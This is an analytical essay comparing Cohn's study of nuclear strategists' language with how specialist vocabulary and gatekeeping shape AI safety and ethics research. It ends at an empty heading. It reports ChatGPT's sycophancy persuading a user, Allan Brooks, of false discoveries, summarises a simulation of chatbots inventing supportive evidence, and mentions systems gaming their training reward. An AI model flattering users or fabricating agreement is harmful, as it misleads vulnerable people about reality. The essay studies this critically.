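# How specialist language and expert gatekeeping shape which AI risk questions get asked

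## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) share a technical vocabulary, a small number of laboratories, funders and conferences, and informal rules about whose opinion counts. Critics say this narrows the questions they consider. Carol Cohn made the same charge against American nuclear strategists in the 1980s, after spending a year among them. Defenders answer that specialisation makes hard questions tractable, and that this community took up the danger of losing control of AI when most credentialed experts dismissed it.

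The case of Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, illustrates the kind of hazard the critics have in mind. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next three weeks, in a conversation of more than a million words, the chatbot's replies persuaded him that he had discovered a new mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. He wrote to the police and to security agencies to warn them. He stopped believing this when he put the claims to a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini.

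Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole conversation and described a fault that the company could have measured, as Nolan reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025). Researchers call the fault sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Adler ran classifiers, programs that label messages for particular traits, over a stretch of more than 200 messages. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that they found unwavering agreement in 86 per cent of the chatbot's messages and praise for Brooks's uniqueness in 91 per cent. OpenAI had developed those classifiers in research with MIT, according to Futurism, but Adler complained that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". His description leads to questions such as how often a model behaves this way, which detector catches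 it, and what should happen when the detector fires.

Brooks, by contrast, told CTV News about paranoia, lost sleep and a ruined career, and wondered what Canadians would do with a human who posed as a therapist: "How would we hold them accountable?" According to Milton, his lawsuit against OpenAI demands warning labels, an independent monitor and regular disclosure of the company's safety tests. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), other members of the support group he helped found described broken marriages and isolation. These accounts raise the questions of who owes what to the person harmed, and who checks the company.

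The contrast is one of emphasis, because Adler also faulted OpenAI's support staff, who had answered Brooks's reports with advice on personalisation settings, and Brooks's lawyers included the classifier percentages in their complaint. Still, looking at the classifiers alone would not lead anyone to ask about warning labels.

### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety is the field that aims to prevent harm from AI. That definition covers any harm, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found that the field's researchers often speak as if the subject were catastrophes caused by future systems, and treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal. The field grew out of arguments by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that a machine more intelligent than people might escape their control. They considered this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction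 or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into engineering tasks, such as keeping a system from gaming the reward that trains it. Much of the work is now called alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as intended, though people disagree about whose intentions count.

AI ethics studies the social harms of AI systems in use, such as discrimination and lack of accountability. Its researchers draw on law, critical theory and the social study of technology, and its two main conferences both began in 2018. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to institutions and data that carry old inequalities into new systems, and look for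 remedies in regulation and in involving affected people in design. The two groups publish largely separately. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compiled a catalogue of risks from both literatures. It lists "sycophancy" under AI safety and "emotional over-reliance" under AI ethics, though both terms fit what happened to Brooks.

### Jargon, abstraction and what they buy

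Jargon is the words, acronyms and set phrases that members of a specialist group understand and outsiders generally do not. Making Science Public's *Public engagement with AI* describes following AI researchers on social media and finding that their sentences might as well have been ancient Greek. A lay reader takes "alignment" to mean that a system is good or safe in some general way, while the researchers may mean a specific problem such as "distributional shift", where a system meets conditions unlike those of its training. The piece also acknowledges that these terms mark important distinctions.

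An abstraction describes a situation by a few chosen features and leaves out the rest, so that people can reason about it. Jargon often carries an abstraction with it, but not always, and an abstraction written in plain words can also narrow what people consider. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) is a good example, since Brooks is one of the cases it starts from. Its imaginary user is unsure about a single yes-or-no fact. In each round she states an opinion, the chatbot draws two pieces of evidence and reports on one, and she revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. With probability π the chatbot picks, or invents, the report that best supports what she has just said. Otherwise it reports a true item at random.

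In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, each piece of evidence points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5. If a user believes the chatbot is impartial, each misleading report therefore multiplies her odds on the false belief by 1.5. One such report raises her confidence in it from 50 to 60 per cent, and a surplus of twelve misleading reports over accurate ones takes her past 99 per cent, the level the researchers count as catastrophic. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value of π. Catastrophe was very rare when π was zero and happened half the time when π was one. Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate, because it could then select facts but not invent them. Warning the user also lowered the rate, but even both measures together did not eliminate the effect.

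That result would be hard to get from stories about victims, because readers might suppose the victims were gullible. The simulated user makes no reasoning errors. But she also has no job or children, and the model includes no company that anyone could sue. Chandra and colleagues describe their question as a narrow one about belief, and mention that real cases also involve spending excessive hours with the chatbot and withdrawing from friends.

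The example also shows how expertise is useful. Because π has an exact definition, strangers can use it to mean the same thing without explaining it each time. Other researchers can estimate it for real chatbots (one team's estimates ranged from 50 to 70 per cent), rerun the published code to look for mistakes, and add the missing features. Anyone who wants the field to use everyday language has to say how much of this they would give up.

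### How a field could narrow its questions

A research agenda is the set of questions a field treats as worth asking at a given time. Critics who say the AI risk community's agenda is too narrow have at least three different mechanisms in mind, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Specialists may have no words for a concern. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, discusses the phrase "existential risk", which refers to risks to humanity as a whole, and recalls a remark by Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, at the British AI safety summit in November 2023. Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang reads this as the question "safety for whom?", which seems beside the point to people who are thinking about all of humanity. Yet Harris was able to ask it using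 the field's own word. Her remark is some evidence against the claim that a vocabulary can make a question unthinkable, which is much stronger than the claim that it can make a question awkward or easy to miss.

A second possibility is that the concern has a name but the people who hold it are not heard. This would be expert enclosure, the restriction of a debate to people with the approved credentials, language, contacts or access. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that where a discipline's boundary is drawn determines which researchers are treated as experts and who joins the public and political conversation. Brooks's dealings with OpenAI seem to be a small example. He sent detailed reports and got largely generic replies, while Adler, a former insider, used the company's own classifiers to produce an analysis that the press took up. The example is weak, though, because a support desk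 is not a research field and *The New York Times* had told Brooks's story two months before Adler published.

Gatekeeping means decisions by insiders about who is admitted, funded, published or taken seriously. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disputes over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, and over which ways of framing a problem deserve funding. Much gatekeeping happens early and leaves no record. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, interviewed a doctoral student whose adviser cared only about improving scores on standard tests. The student planned to "shoehorn in" topics that seemed important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee's mentors opposed any work with human subjects. A search of rejected papers would miss both cases because no journal rejected anything.

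### Other reasons a question might go missing

Specialists may drop a question because they regard it as settled, so its absence from their agenda is not by itself a sign of gatekeeping. For example, Chandra and colleagues do not ask whether chatbots flatter their users, because earlier studies had established that they do.

A question may also be intractable, at least with a given field's tools. Roytburg and Miller describe an engineer's objection to AI ethics that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right without including any instruction that someone designing or training a model could carry out. The opposite complaint, that attention to speculative catastrophes draws money and talent away from present harms, is about priorities and would still apply if both fields' questions were tractable.

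Researchers may also leave a question alone because it is someone else's job. Courts and legislatures decide who is liable for a chatbot's replies, and a computer scientist who leaves that question to them is not suppressing it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry that a forced merger would dilute. They also note that two fields can both neglect the problems that lie between them.

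Lack of time and money deserves more attention than critics usually give it. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about what keeps them from studying people directly, through interviews, surveys or experiments. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, against 1.3 for simply preferring not to do such work. One interviewee estimated the cost of a study with human participants at 300,000 dollars, while another estimated under a thousand for a computational paper. The researchers were reporting on themselves, most were recruited through a single conference, and people may not notice a preference that everyone around them shares. Lack of funding can also reflect gatekeeping, because somebody decides which grants to award. Even so, the ranking counts against any account that explains researchers' choices by taste and status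 alone.

The last rival explanation is that people's concerns determine which vocabulary they learn, rather than the reverse. People who already fear losing control of AI have a reason to learn the vocabulary of alignment, and people who care about discrimination have a reason to learn a different one. The two groups would then ask different questions even if vocabulary had no influence on their concerns.

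### A test for omitted questions

An omitted question is a consequential question that people could have asked at the time and did not pursue. To blame language or gatekeeping for one, a critic has to establish four things:

1. The question mattered: an answer could have changed a decision, or an estimate of who would come to harm.
2. People could have asked it at the time, with the knowledge and methods they then had.
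3. The field did not pursue it. A remark in passing does not amount to pursuit.
4. Language or gatekeeping explains the neglect, and cost or lack of evidence does not.

Hindsight makes the second condition look easier than it is. The fourth is the one that most accusations leave out.

Brooks's case meets the test's first two conditions but not the third. The question here is whether a chatbot's flattery could feed a delusion, and it plainly mattered. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. Michigan Public calculated that this comes to some 560,000 of 800 million users, though that is a count of people with signs of illness, not of people harmed by a chatbot. People could also have asked the question, since OpenAI had publicly withdrawn an over-flattering update about a week before Brooks's first conversation. The third condition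 fails because specialists had studied sycophancy for years and had built detectors for it. The problem was that the detectors were not used, and commercial haste is at least as plausible an explanation for that as jargon. Milton reports that OpenAI cut the safety testing of the model Brooks used to a single week to launch before Google; the company denies having cut corners.

Brooks's own question, about accountability, is a founding concern of AI ethics but a much smaller one in AI safety. Whether anyone omitted it depends on which community's agenda we examine, so anyone who accuses experts of narrowing the questions has to say which community they mean.

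Different kinds of evidence bear on different conditions. A participant observer can notice her own questions changing as she learns a specialist language, but she is only one case. Organisational histories record what analysts chose to count and what they had been told about what they left out. Studies of terms show what a vocabulary covers, and experiments can separate the effect of jargon from the effect of the kind of person who adopts it. Publication records and surveys measure how separate communities are, but not why. The best evidence for the second and third conditions comes from dated cases, where one can check who raised a question, when, and what the experts did with it.

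## A year of participant observation among nuclear strategists

In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) describes going to a summer workshop on nuclear weapons in 1984 and staying for a year. The forty-eight participants were all college teachers, and ten were women. The lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilians who moved between universities, think tanks and government and supplied the theory behind American nuclear policy. They worked on how to deter an attack, manage the arms race and fight a nuclear war if deterrence failed. Cohn, a feminist who opposed the weapons, listened for two weeks and could not understand how anyone could discuss such things so calmly. When the university's centre for defence technology and arms control invited her to stay on, she accepted to find out.

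Her method was participant observation, which means joining in the life of the group being studied. She attended lectures, talked with analysts, interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training, and learned to speak as they did. She liked many of the men and found them funny, intelligent and decent, so she looked for an explanation in their language rather than in callousness. She called the language technostrategic because the strategists' reasoning was so closely tied to technology and to technical methods such as game theory and mathematical modelling. Mathematicians and economists had invented much of the theory, some of them at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the Air Force.

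### Four stages

At first Cohn mostly listened. The analysts called bombs "reentry vehicles", attacks on cities "countervalue attacks" and dead civilians "collateral damage". A "clean bomb" was one that released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation, though the blast also killed people. Other terms were sexual or domestic. Submarine crews called the compartment that held their missiles the Christmas tree farm, and an officer showing visitors round one submarine asked if they would like to "pat the missile". Cohn declined to infer the men's motives from this imagery, since they had not invented it. She thought it helped them feel that the weapons were small and manageable.

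Next Cohn learned to speak the strategists' language. She had expected acronyms to save time and shut out outsiders, but she had not expected to enjoy them. (A submarine-launched cruise missile, or SLCM, was a "slick'em".) The more of these conversations she joined, the less nuclear war frightened her. She explains this partly by the effort of decoding the terms, which took up attention she had meant to give to the weapons, and partly by the language's point of view. She compares a novelist's account of a nuclear attack, based on survivors' memories, with a general's remark about keeping communications working in a "nuclear environment". The novelist describes faceless people screaming in black dust, while the general, who needs to know whether his side can go on fighting, describes jamming and damage to systems. In Cohn's view, people who speak technostrategic language can speak only as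 users of the weapons, not as victims.

In the third stage, which she calls dialogue, she began to question the strategists' assumptions. She wondered why the United States needed bombers and land-based missiles when no enemy could find its submarines, and why planners prepared for everything the Soviet Union could do without seriously trying to judge what it meant to do. She decided to ask in plain English, to see whether a well-informed person could hold a knowledgeable conversation without jargon. However complex her questions were, the men answered as if she were ignorant or simple-minded, and it did not seem to occur to them that she was avoiding jargon on purpose. She disliked this and soon gave up on plain English. When she began to use terms like "escalation dominance" and "subholocaust engagements", they discussed her questions at length and in detail.

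This trial is the closest the study comes to an experiment, and it is decent evidence of expert enclosure because the analysts received the same speaker differently when she changed her vocabulary. But she does not say how many conversations she had in each style, and her questions may have improved as she learned the jargon. The trial also cannot show how the analysts would have treated a man who spoke plain English.

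Using the jargon got the analysts to listen to her, but she found that she could no longer say what she had come to say. The word "peace" was not part of their vocabulary. Its nearest equivalent was "strategic stability", which referred to a balance in the numbers and types of weapons and left out the political, social and psychological conditions that "peace" implies. Anyone who said "peace" also marked herself as a soft-headed activist. That penalty seems to have mattered more than the missing term, since the analysts knew the word and laughed at Ronald Reagan for naming the MX, a new ten-warhead missile, "the Peacekeeper".

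The term "stability" may have been less narrow than Cohn thought. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, an essay on Benjamin Wilson's history of the same name, concludes that the term concealed more than it clarified, because scientists could make it mean whatever they needed. *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research*, by Brown (1989), a weapons scientist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, supports this. Brown quotes Robert McNamara, a former defence secretary, who thought that a stable balance needed five hundred weapons at most. Brown himself invokes stability to argue for modernising the arsenal continuously. Using the same term did not settle their disagreement, and may have hidden how large it was. Matias suspects that "safety" and "alignment" play a similar part in debates about AI.

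Cohn calls her last stage "the terror". Within weeks she had stopped noticing the language, and she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. She would get excited about a new strategic argument against using nuclear weapons first, then realise with a shock that she had been treating the moral argument as insufficient. At other times she compared two arms control proposals and was pleased to find assumptions they shared, such as that the superpowers would always be in conflict or that the arms race should be managed rather than ended. She then realised that she had known this before she arrived.

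She concludes from these lapses that learning the language is "transformative, rather than additive". An analyst had advised her to learn the technical terms first and decide afterwards whether they were relevant, but she argues that by then the learner's sense of what is relevant has changed. The forgotten insight is the most valuable observation in the study because her question had stopped occurring to her without anyone suppressing it.

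### "Regime A" and the reference point

Cohn came to think that euphemism was the lesser problem, because planners' calculations would come out the same if they had to say "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage". Her main example is a passage about a hypothetical arms control arrangement, "regime A", in which both superpowers have given up multiple-warhead missiles, so each missile carries one warhead. An attacker needs about two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo (its underground launch shaft), and so would use up about two missiles to destroy one. According to the passage, neither side has any incentive to strike first, because the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed".

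Suppose that each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles and that destroying a missile takes two warheads. An attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys 500 enemy missiles and has none left to face the other 500. One who fires half destroys 250 and has 500 left against 750. Striking first always leaves the attacker with fewer missiles than the enemy. Now suppose that each side puts the same 1,000 warheads on 100 missiles, ten to a missile. An attacker can destroy all 100 enemy missiles with 200 warheads, which uses only twenty missiles and leaves eighty. In general, a missile with *w* warheads can destroy *w*/2 enemy missiles, so by this measure striking first gives an advantage whenever *w* is greater than two. Because both sides can make this calculation, strategists feared that in a crisis each would feel pressure to "use 'em or lose 'em".

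Cohn understood the passage only when she asked about its reference point, the thing whose gains and losses the theory counts, and found that it was the weapons. In the single-warhead example, one country has suffered a thousand nuclear explosions and the other none, yet the undamaged country is "worse off" because it has fewer missiles.

Cohn sets this kind of reasoning beside official estimates of deaths from a "surgically clean" attack, one aimed only at weapons and command centres. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, projected between 2 million and 20 million immediate deaths. A 1975 Defense Department study estimated 18.3 million, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, using different assumptions, estimated 50 million. Cohn takes all these figures from two other writers, and none of the figures describes regime A. Her point still holds, because replacing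 2 million deaths with 50 million would not change the missile calculation.

Cohn's example has weaknesses, though. The passage comes from a *New Republic* article in which the columnist Charles Krauthammer summarised the reasoning, not from anyone at the centre where she worked. She did often hear the companion argument, that missiles with many warheads tempt their owners to strike first. She also reads the passage ungenerously. The calculation is meant to show whether a frightened government could protect itself by firing first. An attacker that has fired everything still faces 500 surviving missiles, and its own cities will soon be hit if the victim retaliates. An arrangement that removes the temptation to strike first may save millions of lives, even though the calculation doesn't count them.

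The passage is wrong, however, to say that neither side would have *any* incentive to strike. Arithmetic about silos cannot establish that, because governments also go to war for political ends or in panic. Cohn makes a similar criticism of the theory of "limited nuclear war", which is more damaging than her complaint about the reference point. The theory assumed that leaders would be calm, know exactly what had hit them and be able to match their reply to it. It left out broken communications and field commanders who had small nuclear weapons available while losing a battle. Those omissions affect whether the theory's predictions would come true, which matters even to someone who cares only about weapons.

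Cohn cites interviews by Steven Kull in which some strategists seemed to recognise, at least some of the time, that their models did not match the real world. They justified using the models by saying that other people believed in them, but could not name these people when asked. So these strategists could still doubt the models despite being fluent in the language.

The death estimates count against another of Cohn's claims, that the language offers "no way to talk about human death". Two of the three came from the Defense Department and the arms control agency, so people inside the government had asked how many would die. If the field is American nuclear planning as a whole, the charge fails the third condition of the test for omitted questions. It has more force against the strategists themselves, who told Cohn that such questions were perfectly valid but separate, and outside their expertise.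 An analyst who counts missiles can then leave deaths to a colleague and never have to use the colleague's answer.

Even when people have heard the number of deaths and have the words to object, they may not feel free to do so. Rofer, who spent thirty-five years as a chemist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, retells an example in *The Limiting Language of Nuclear Strategists*. It comes from a chapter that Cohn published in 1993. A physicist taking part in a discussion of nuclear war noticed that the group was speaking of "only" thirty million deaths. When he said so, the others made him ashamed of having spoken. In the same chapter, Cohn's team in a war game refused to use its nuclear weapons, and the other players called her a wimp.

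### Learning the language or staying unheard

Critics of nuclear policy therefore faced a dilemma, as outsiders to other expert fields have. If they refused to learn the language, people in government would not take them seriously. If they learned it, they limited what they could say and risked coming to think like the people they opposed. Cohn had no solution, but she did not advise critics against learning the language and said that her own year had been worthwhile. Her immersion kept her from asking some questions but led her to others that she says she could not have arrived at from outside. By the end she was asking which people and institutions were responsible for constantly modernising the arsenal, and what a truly defensive defence policy would look like.

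In her conclusion, Cohn suggests that technostrategic talk is more of a "gloss" that makes decisions look reasonable after officials have made them on quite different grounds. Critics who learn the language to gain influence assume that officials use it to make their decisions, which she thinks is largely an illusion.

If she is right, the narrowness of the language cannot explain why the United States built the weapons it did, because the country would have built them anyway. This is in tension with her opening claim that the language "both reflects and shapes" American nuclear strategy. The two claims can be partly reconciled, since the language might shape what analysts study while having little effect on what governments buy. A debate about warhead ratios might also distract outsiders from asking who profits from the warheads. But she did her fieldwork among analysts and students and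 did not follow any decision from proposal to outcome, so it is much weaker evidence about policy than about the questions analysts asked.

### One observer and no comparison group

Musgrave, in *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran*, a lecture for his course on nuclear politics, fairly describes the study as "one person's experience of one sliver of nuclear life". Cohn had strong prior convictions, and her 1987 claims rest mainly on what she noticed about herself at one institution, though she also toured a submarine base and visited the headquarters that watches for missile attacks on North America. Cohn (2006), in *Motives and methods*, reports that the experience led her to a much larger study at many sites.

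The lack of a comparison group is the more serious problem. A year among surgeons or insurance actuaries might have left her equally detached from the people behind the cases. If so, she was describing what happens to anyone who works with a grim subject every day, and the particular vocabulary matters less. She also could not separate the effects of the language from those of the setting in which she learned it. The workshop gave its participants fine lodgings, a large honorarium, a "Temporary Privilege Card" for the athletics facilities and lunches beside political figures, and the lecturers casually mentioned what they had told Kennedy.

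Musgrave thinks that people change because they want to belong to the group, and that their language follows. A member could use any words he liked, but the others would throw him out of the club, "and the club is great". On this view, teaching strategists to speak plainly would not widen the range of questions they ask unless the club also changed its conditions of entry. Musgrave adds that talk about nuclear weapons has become much cruder since the 1980s, with presidents threatening on social media to end civilisation. If so, people can become casual about nuclear war without euphemisms.

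Cohn's own experience is evidence against the strongest reading of her thesis, that learning the specialist language makes a person unable to think certain thoughts. She describes repeatedly coming to her senses after a day or two, and at the end of the year she wrote one of the best-known attacks on the field. She documents a lapse of attention that she could reverse, which is a more modest and more believable finding.

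Interviews with other insiders partly support these observations. *The "Consensual Straitjacket"* (Hurlburt, Weingarten and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with twenty-three women who had worked on American nuclear policy at various times since the 1970s. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, recalled that one had to "master the orthodoxy" and the technical details before having an opinion. Another interviewee said it took twenty or twenty-five years of experience "to even raise your hand". A mentor told Elaine Bunn, later a senior Pentagon official, that she had to work on targeting as well as arms control or nobody would take her seriously.

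The same women described arms control and non-proliferation as more open to newcomers and new ideas than the study of deterrence. By Cohn's account, arms controllers spoke technostrategic language too. If the two communities share much of their vocabulary, something else must help explain why deterrence is more closed. The interviewees pointed to a small group of long-serving insiders who decided which ideas and people to consider. However, the report is not an independent check on Cohn's argument, because Hurlburt and colleagues interviewed no men and thank Cohn for discussing early ideas for the project.

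### Gusterson at Livermore

Hugh Gusterson's *Nuclear Rites* (1996) is the best comparison, because he studied the people who designed the bombs and stayed longer. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, he was an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco until a Livermore scientist impressed him in a public debate. He moved to Livermore in 1987 to study the laboratory as an anthropologist, and MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) puts his time there at two and a half years. He saw his subjects outside of lectures. In an interview recorded in 2008 with the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, he said he had shared houses with laboratory employees, gone to a different church each week and joined the laboratory's singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams.

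Some of what Gusterson heard closely matches Cohn's account. The designers always called a bomb a "device", and they said "carbonized" instead of incinerated when they spoke of people. They also used many metaphors of birth. Some academics have read these as a sign of men's envy, but when Gusterson asked the scientists, they replied that everyone describes creative work that way. He still wondered whether it was a form of denial.

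Gusterson gives more weight than Cohn does to how the laboratory trained people. A young designer served an apprenticeship that ended when he got a nuclear test of his own. Designers competed to have their ideas tested, few succeeded, and those who did might work eighty hours a week as the date approached. By the late 1980s the laboratories were running about eighteen tests a year at up to $50 million each. Gusterson told Caldicott that designers were absorbed in their work like a musician making a recording. People this absorbed have little time for other questions, whatever language they use.

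Secrecy narrowed their world further. According to a passage from the book, excerpted on the Los Alamos Study Group's page *Working with Secrets*, it set the scientists apart as a privileged and rather isolated elite, built loyalty to the group, and gave them a vague sense of being watched, which some internalized. Gusterson notes that the laboratory applied its rules unevenly. The same page quotes Debra Rosenthal's research at two other weapons laboratories, where a young designer complained that nobody reviewed his group's work and that people could do it badly without anyone knowing. Scientists could not list classified projects on a public résumé, so the longer they stayed, the harder it was to leave. Secrecy would have isolated them just as much if they had spoken plain English.

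Gusterson quotes critics who say that weapons laboratory staff did not ask whether their work was right. In a passage that LASG reproduces, a former Livermore administrator recalls that most employees had never given the morality of the work much thought, and Rosenthal reports that it was "never a topic of conversation". Gusterson's own findings fit this picture less well. About three-quarters of the people he interviewed were active Christians, and some had protested against the Vietnam War. One told him that he could never work on conventional weapons because that would be immoral, but that nuclear weapons were different because nobody would ever use them. This man had asked the moral question, but his answer depended on a prediction, and he had no reason to ask again as long as he believed it.

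At a January 1989 conference on the ethics of military research, Brown insisted that weapons scientists thought about these matters more than most of the public did. He said that Livermore analysts had found fault with every proposal for basing the MX missile while their own laboratory was designing its warhead, and that they had disputed the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union was probably violating a treaty limit on nuclear tests. Brown was defending his employer, and most of his examples concern whether a system would work or whether the other side was cheating, which experts could argue about entirely in technostrategic language.

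In the mid-1980s several Catholic scientists at Livermore persuaded the bishop of Oakland to sponsor a series of meetings between laboratory staff, academics and clergy. The subjects included the ethics of deterrence and the alternatives to it, and some of the speakers were pacifists. By Brown's account, the two sides talked past each other at first and only gradually began to give direct answers. Nearly a hundred people, not all of them from Livermore, came to the seventh meeting, which the laboratory hosted in December 1988. That was a small number compared with its staff of more than 8,000, and the organisers kept the press out. But insiders had started the meetings, and they were discussing whether to rely on nuclear weapons at all, which is the sort of question that Cohn thought their language shut out.

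A legal question is a better candidate for one that was omitted. Under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States ratified in 1970, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race. Gusterson told Caldicott that around 1990 most people at the weapons laboratories had not heard of this promise. One warhead designer denied that it existed, which annoyed Gusterson so much that he mailed him a photocopy of the treaty. The treaty was public, so jargon cannot explain why they didn't know about the promise. Gusterson also says that the American press reported the commitment much better in later years, so the designers may have been no worse informed than other Americans of the time.

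His own case weakens any claim that living among experts converts people. MIT News reported in 1996 that his views had softened, but in 2008 he still called the United States and Russia by far the largest violators of the treaty.

### Entering the field after reading Cohn

Later researchers have gone into military institutions with Cohn's warning in mind. For *An 'ironic compromise'*, Holvikivi (2025) attended seven courses on gender for soldiers and police officers who were preparing for peacekeeping. When a lieutenant colonel jogged up to her during a coffee break, she told him, "Never run. It scares the troops", an officers' saying she had picked up. He laughed, and they got on well afterwards, but she wondered whether she had betrayed her anti-militarist commitments. She concludes, less bleakly than Cohn, that speaking the language draws a researcher into the institution, but that an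 outsider who speaks it never quite fits and can use her position to unsettle what insiders take for granted.

In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, Larkin (2025) describes how Cohn's article shaped her early career. She read it in 2016 for a class on nuclear politics, as a second-year student at Wellesley, a women's college. The article repelled and intrigued her, and she admits that at nineteen she took the vocabulary it described partly as a dare. She mastered that vocabulary, wrote a doctorate and became a researcher on nuclear strategy at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, which had issued Cohn's study as a working paper in 1987.

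Larkin writes that she has become "inoculated" to the language, even though she knew about the danger. At meetings she has caught herself feeling impatient with newcomers, often women or people from other areas of policy, who recoil from the jargon and fall silent. She attributes her impatience to her own indoctrination and thinks that recoiling is probably the normal response. Larkin noticed in herself the condescension that Cohn had felt from the analysts, so her account adds the gatekeeper's side, which Cohn's 1987 study lacks. Her case is not quite independent of Cohn's, because she had read about Cohn's stages before she went through them and may have recognised in her own life what she had learned from the article to look for.

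Larkin does not conclude that the language is useless. She says that every field has its own, and that most people who work on nuclear weapons want to prevent nuclear war. She has also grown more sympathetic to policymakers, whom she now sees as ordinary people dealing with an extraordinary technology. Moral questions still come up in their meetings, and the closest she has seen nuclear professionals come to a fistfight was over the civilians who might die in a "limited" nuclear exchange. In her experience, professors of nuclear politics assign and praise Cohn's article, but the leading journals publish little work that takes its approach. The questions she lists as still open include how exactly the "gloss" distorts decisions and whether sanitised language makes leaders more willing to use the weapons.

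## Field studies and reporting on the AI safety community

The closest counterpart to Cohn's work in the study of AI safety is probably *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. An epistemic culture is the shared practices by which a community produces knowledge and decides what to believe. The term is neutral, since any established science has such a culture. To explain how the AI safety community sustains itself, Ahmed and colleagues describe four of its activities: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with shared moral convictions and methods. Many of its ideas came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they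 will do the most good.

Ahmed and her colleagues chose to study the AI safety community in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some of the money paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and that the professors thought of it as just another grant. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved. Ahmed had wondered whether the community might be gone by 2023, but it grew.

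The study appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors told Hendrix that they had collected papers about power that other venues would not publish, and that earlier reviewers had often found such papers too negative or too sweeping about the community. Their account may be evidence that computing venues keep critics out. But the study also had a friendlier review than most, and critics of an insular field had set up a small venue of their own.

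### Four routes to a research question

Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined undergraduate who is interested in the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds web forums about the future of humanity and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers from the forums. Her interest in ethics was broad, and the reading and forums determined which part of it she pursued. Ahmed and colleagues say that real people follow much the same path. But the student is invented, and she was looking for like-minded people from the start. To show that the reading and forums changed anyone's questions, a researcher would have to compare students who encountered them with similar students who did not.

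Ahmed also told Hendrix about people who wore effective-altruism merchandise and said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. That fits Musgrave's view of the nuclear strategists, that people want to belong to the club and adopt its language as a result. It also suggests that a person could belong without accepting all of the community's ideas.

Forecasters estimate when something will happen or how likely it is, so people trained in forecasting may spend less time on questions that can't be answered with a date or a probability, such as who should decide whether to build a system. Hendrix recalls that the American senator Chuck Schumer, hosting a forum on AI, went round the room asking people for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.

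Better evidence that forecasts change the agenda comes from the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025). In its 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work gives shorter forecasts as a main reason for spending more and deciding faster. One team there now plans specifically for the case in which AI transforms society within a few years. The post attributes the shorter forecasts largely to rapid progress in AI systems and to AI companies' revenue, so they did not simply spread from one member of the community to another.

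Research papers could steer newcomers by example. A student who learns the field from its papers will probably choose a problem and a method that already appear in them. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that only about 1 per cent of safety papers study people. This is consistent with newcomers following example, but the reason could be cost as easily as habit.

The sponsor of a prize competition sets the question before anyone enters and usually chooses the judges. The competition can attract people who had never thought about the subject and give them a reason to treat the sponsor's question as important. A description of the contests cannot show whether entrants keep working on the question afterwards. A sponsor can also offer a prize for arguments against its own views, which would widen the debate.

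The study therefore offers plausible mechanisms but little evidence of their effects. Ahmed and colleagues, like Cohn, had no comparison group, and they say they deliberately excluded AI ethics and other parallel communities. AI ethics also has reading lists, conferences and funders, and a similar study might find that they steer students just as firmly.

### The field since 2022

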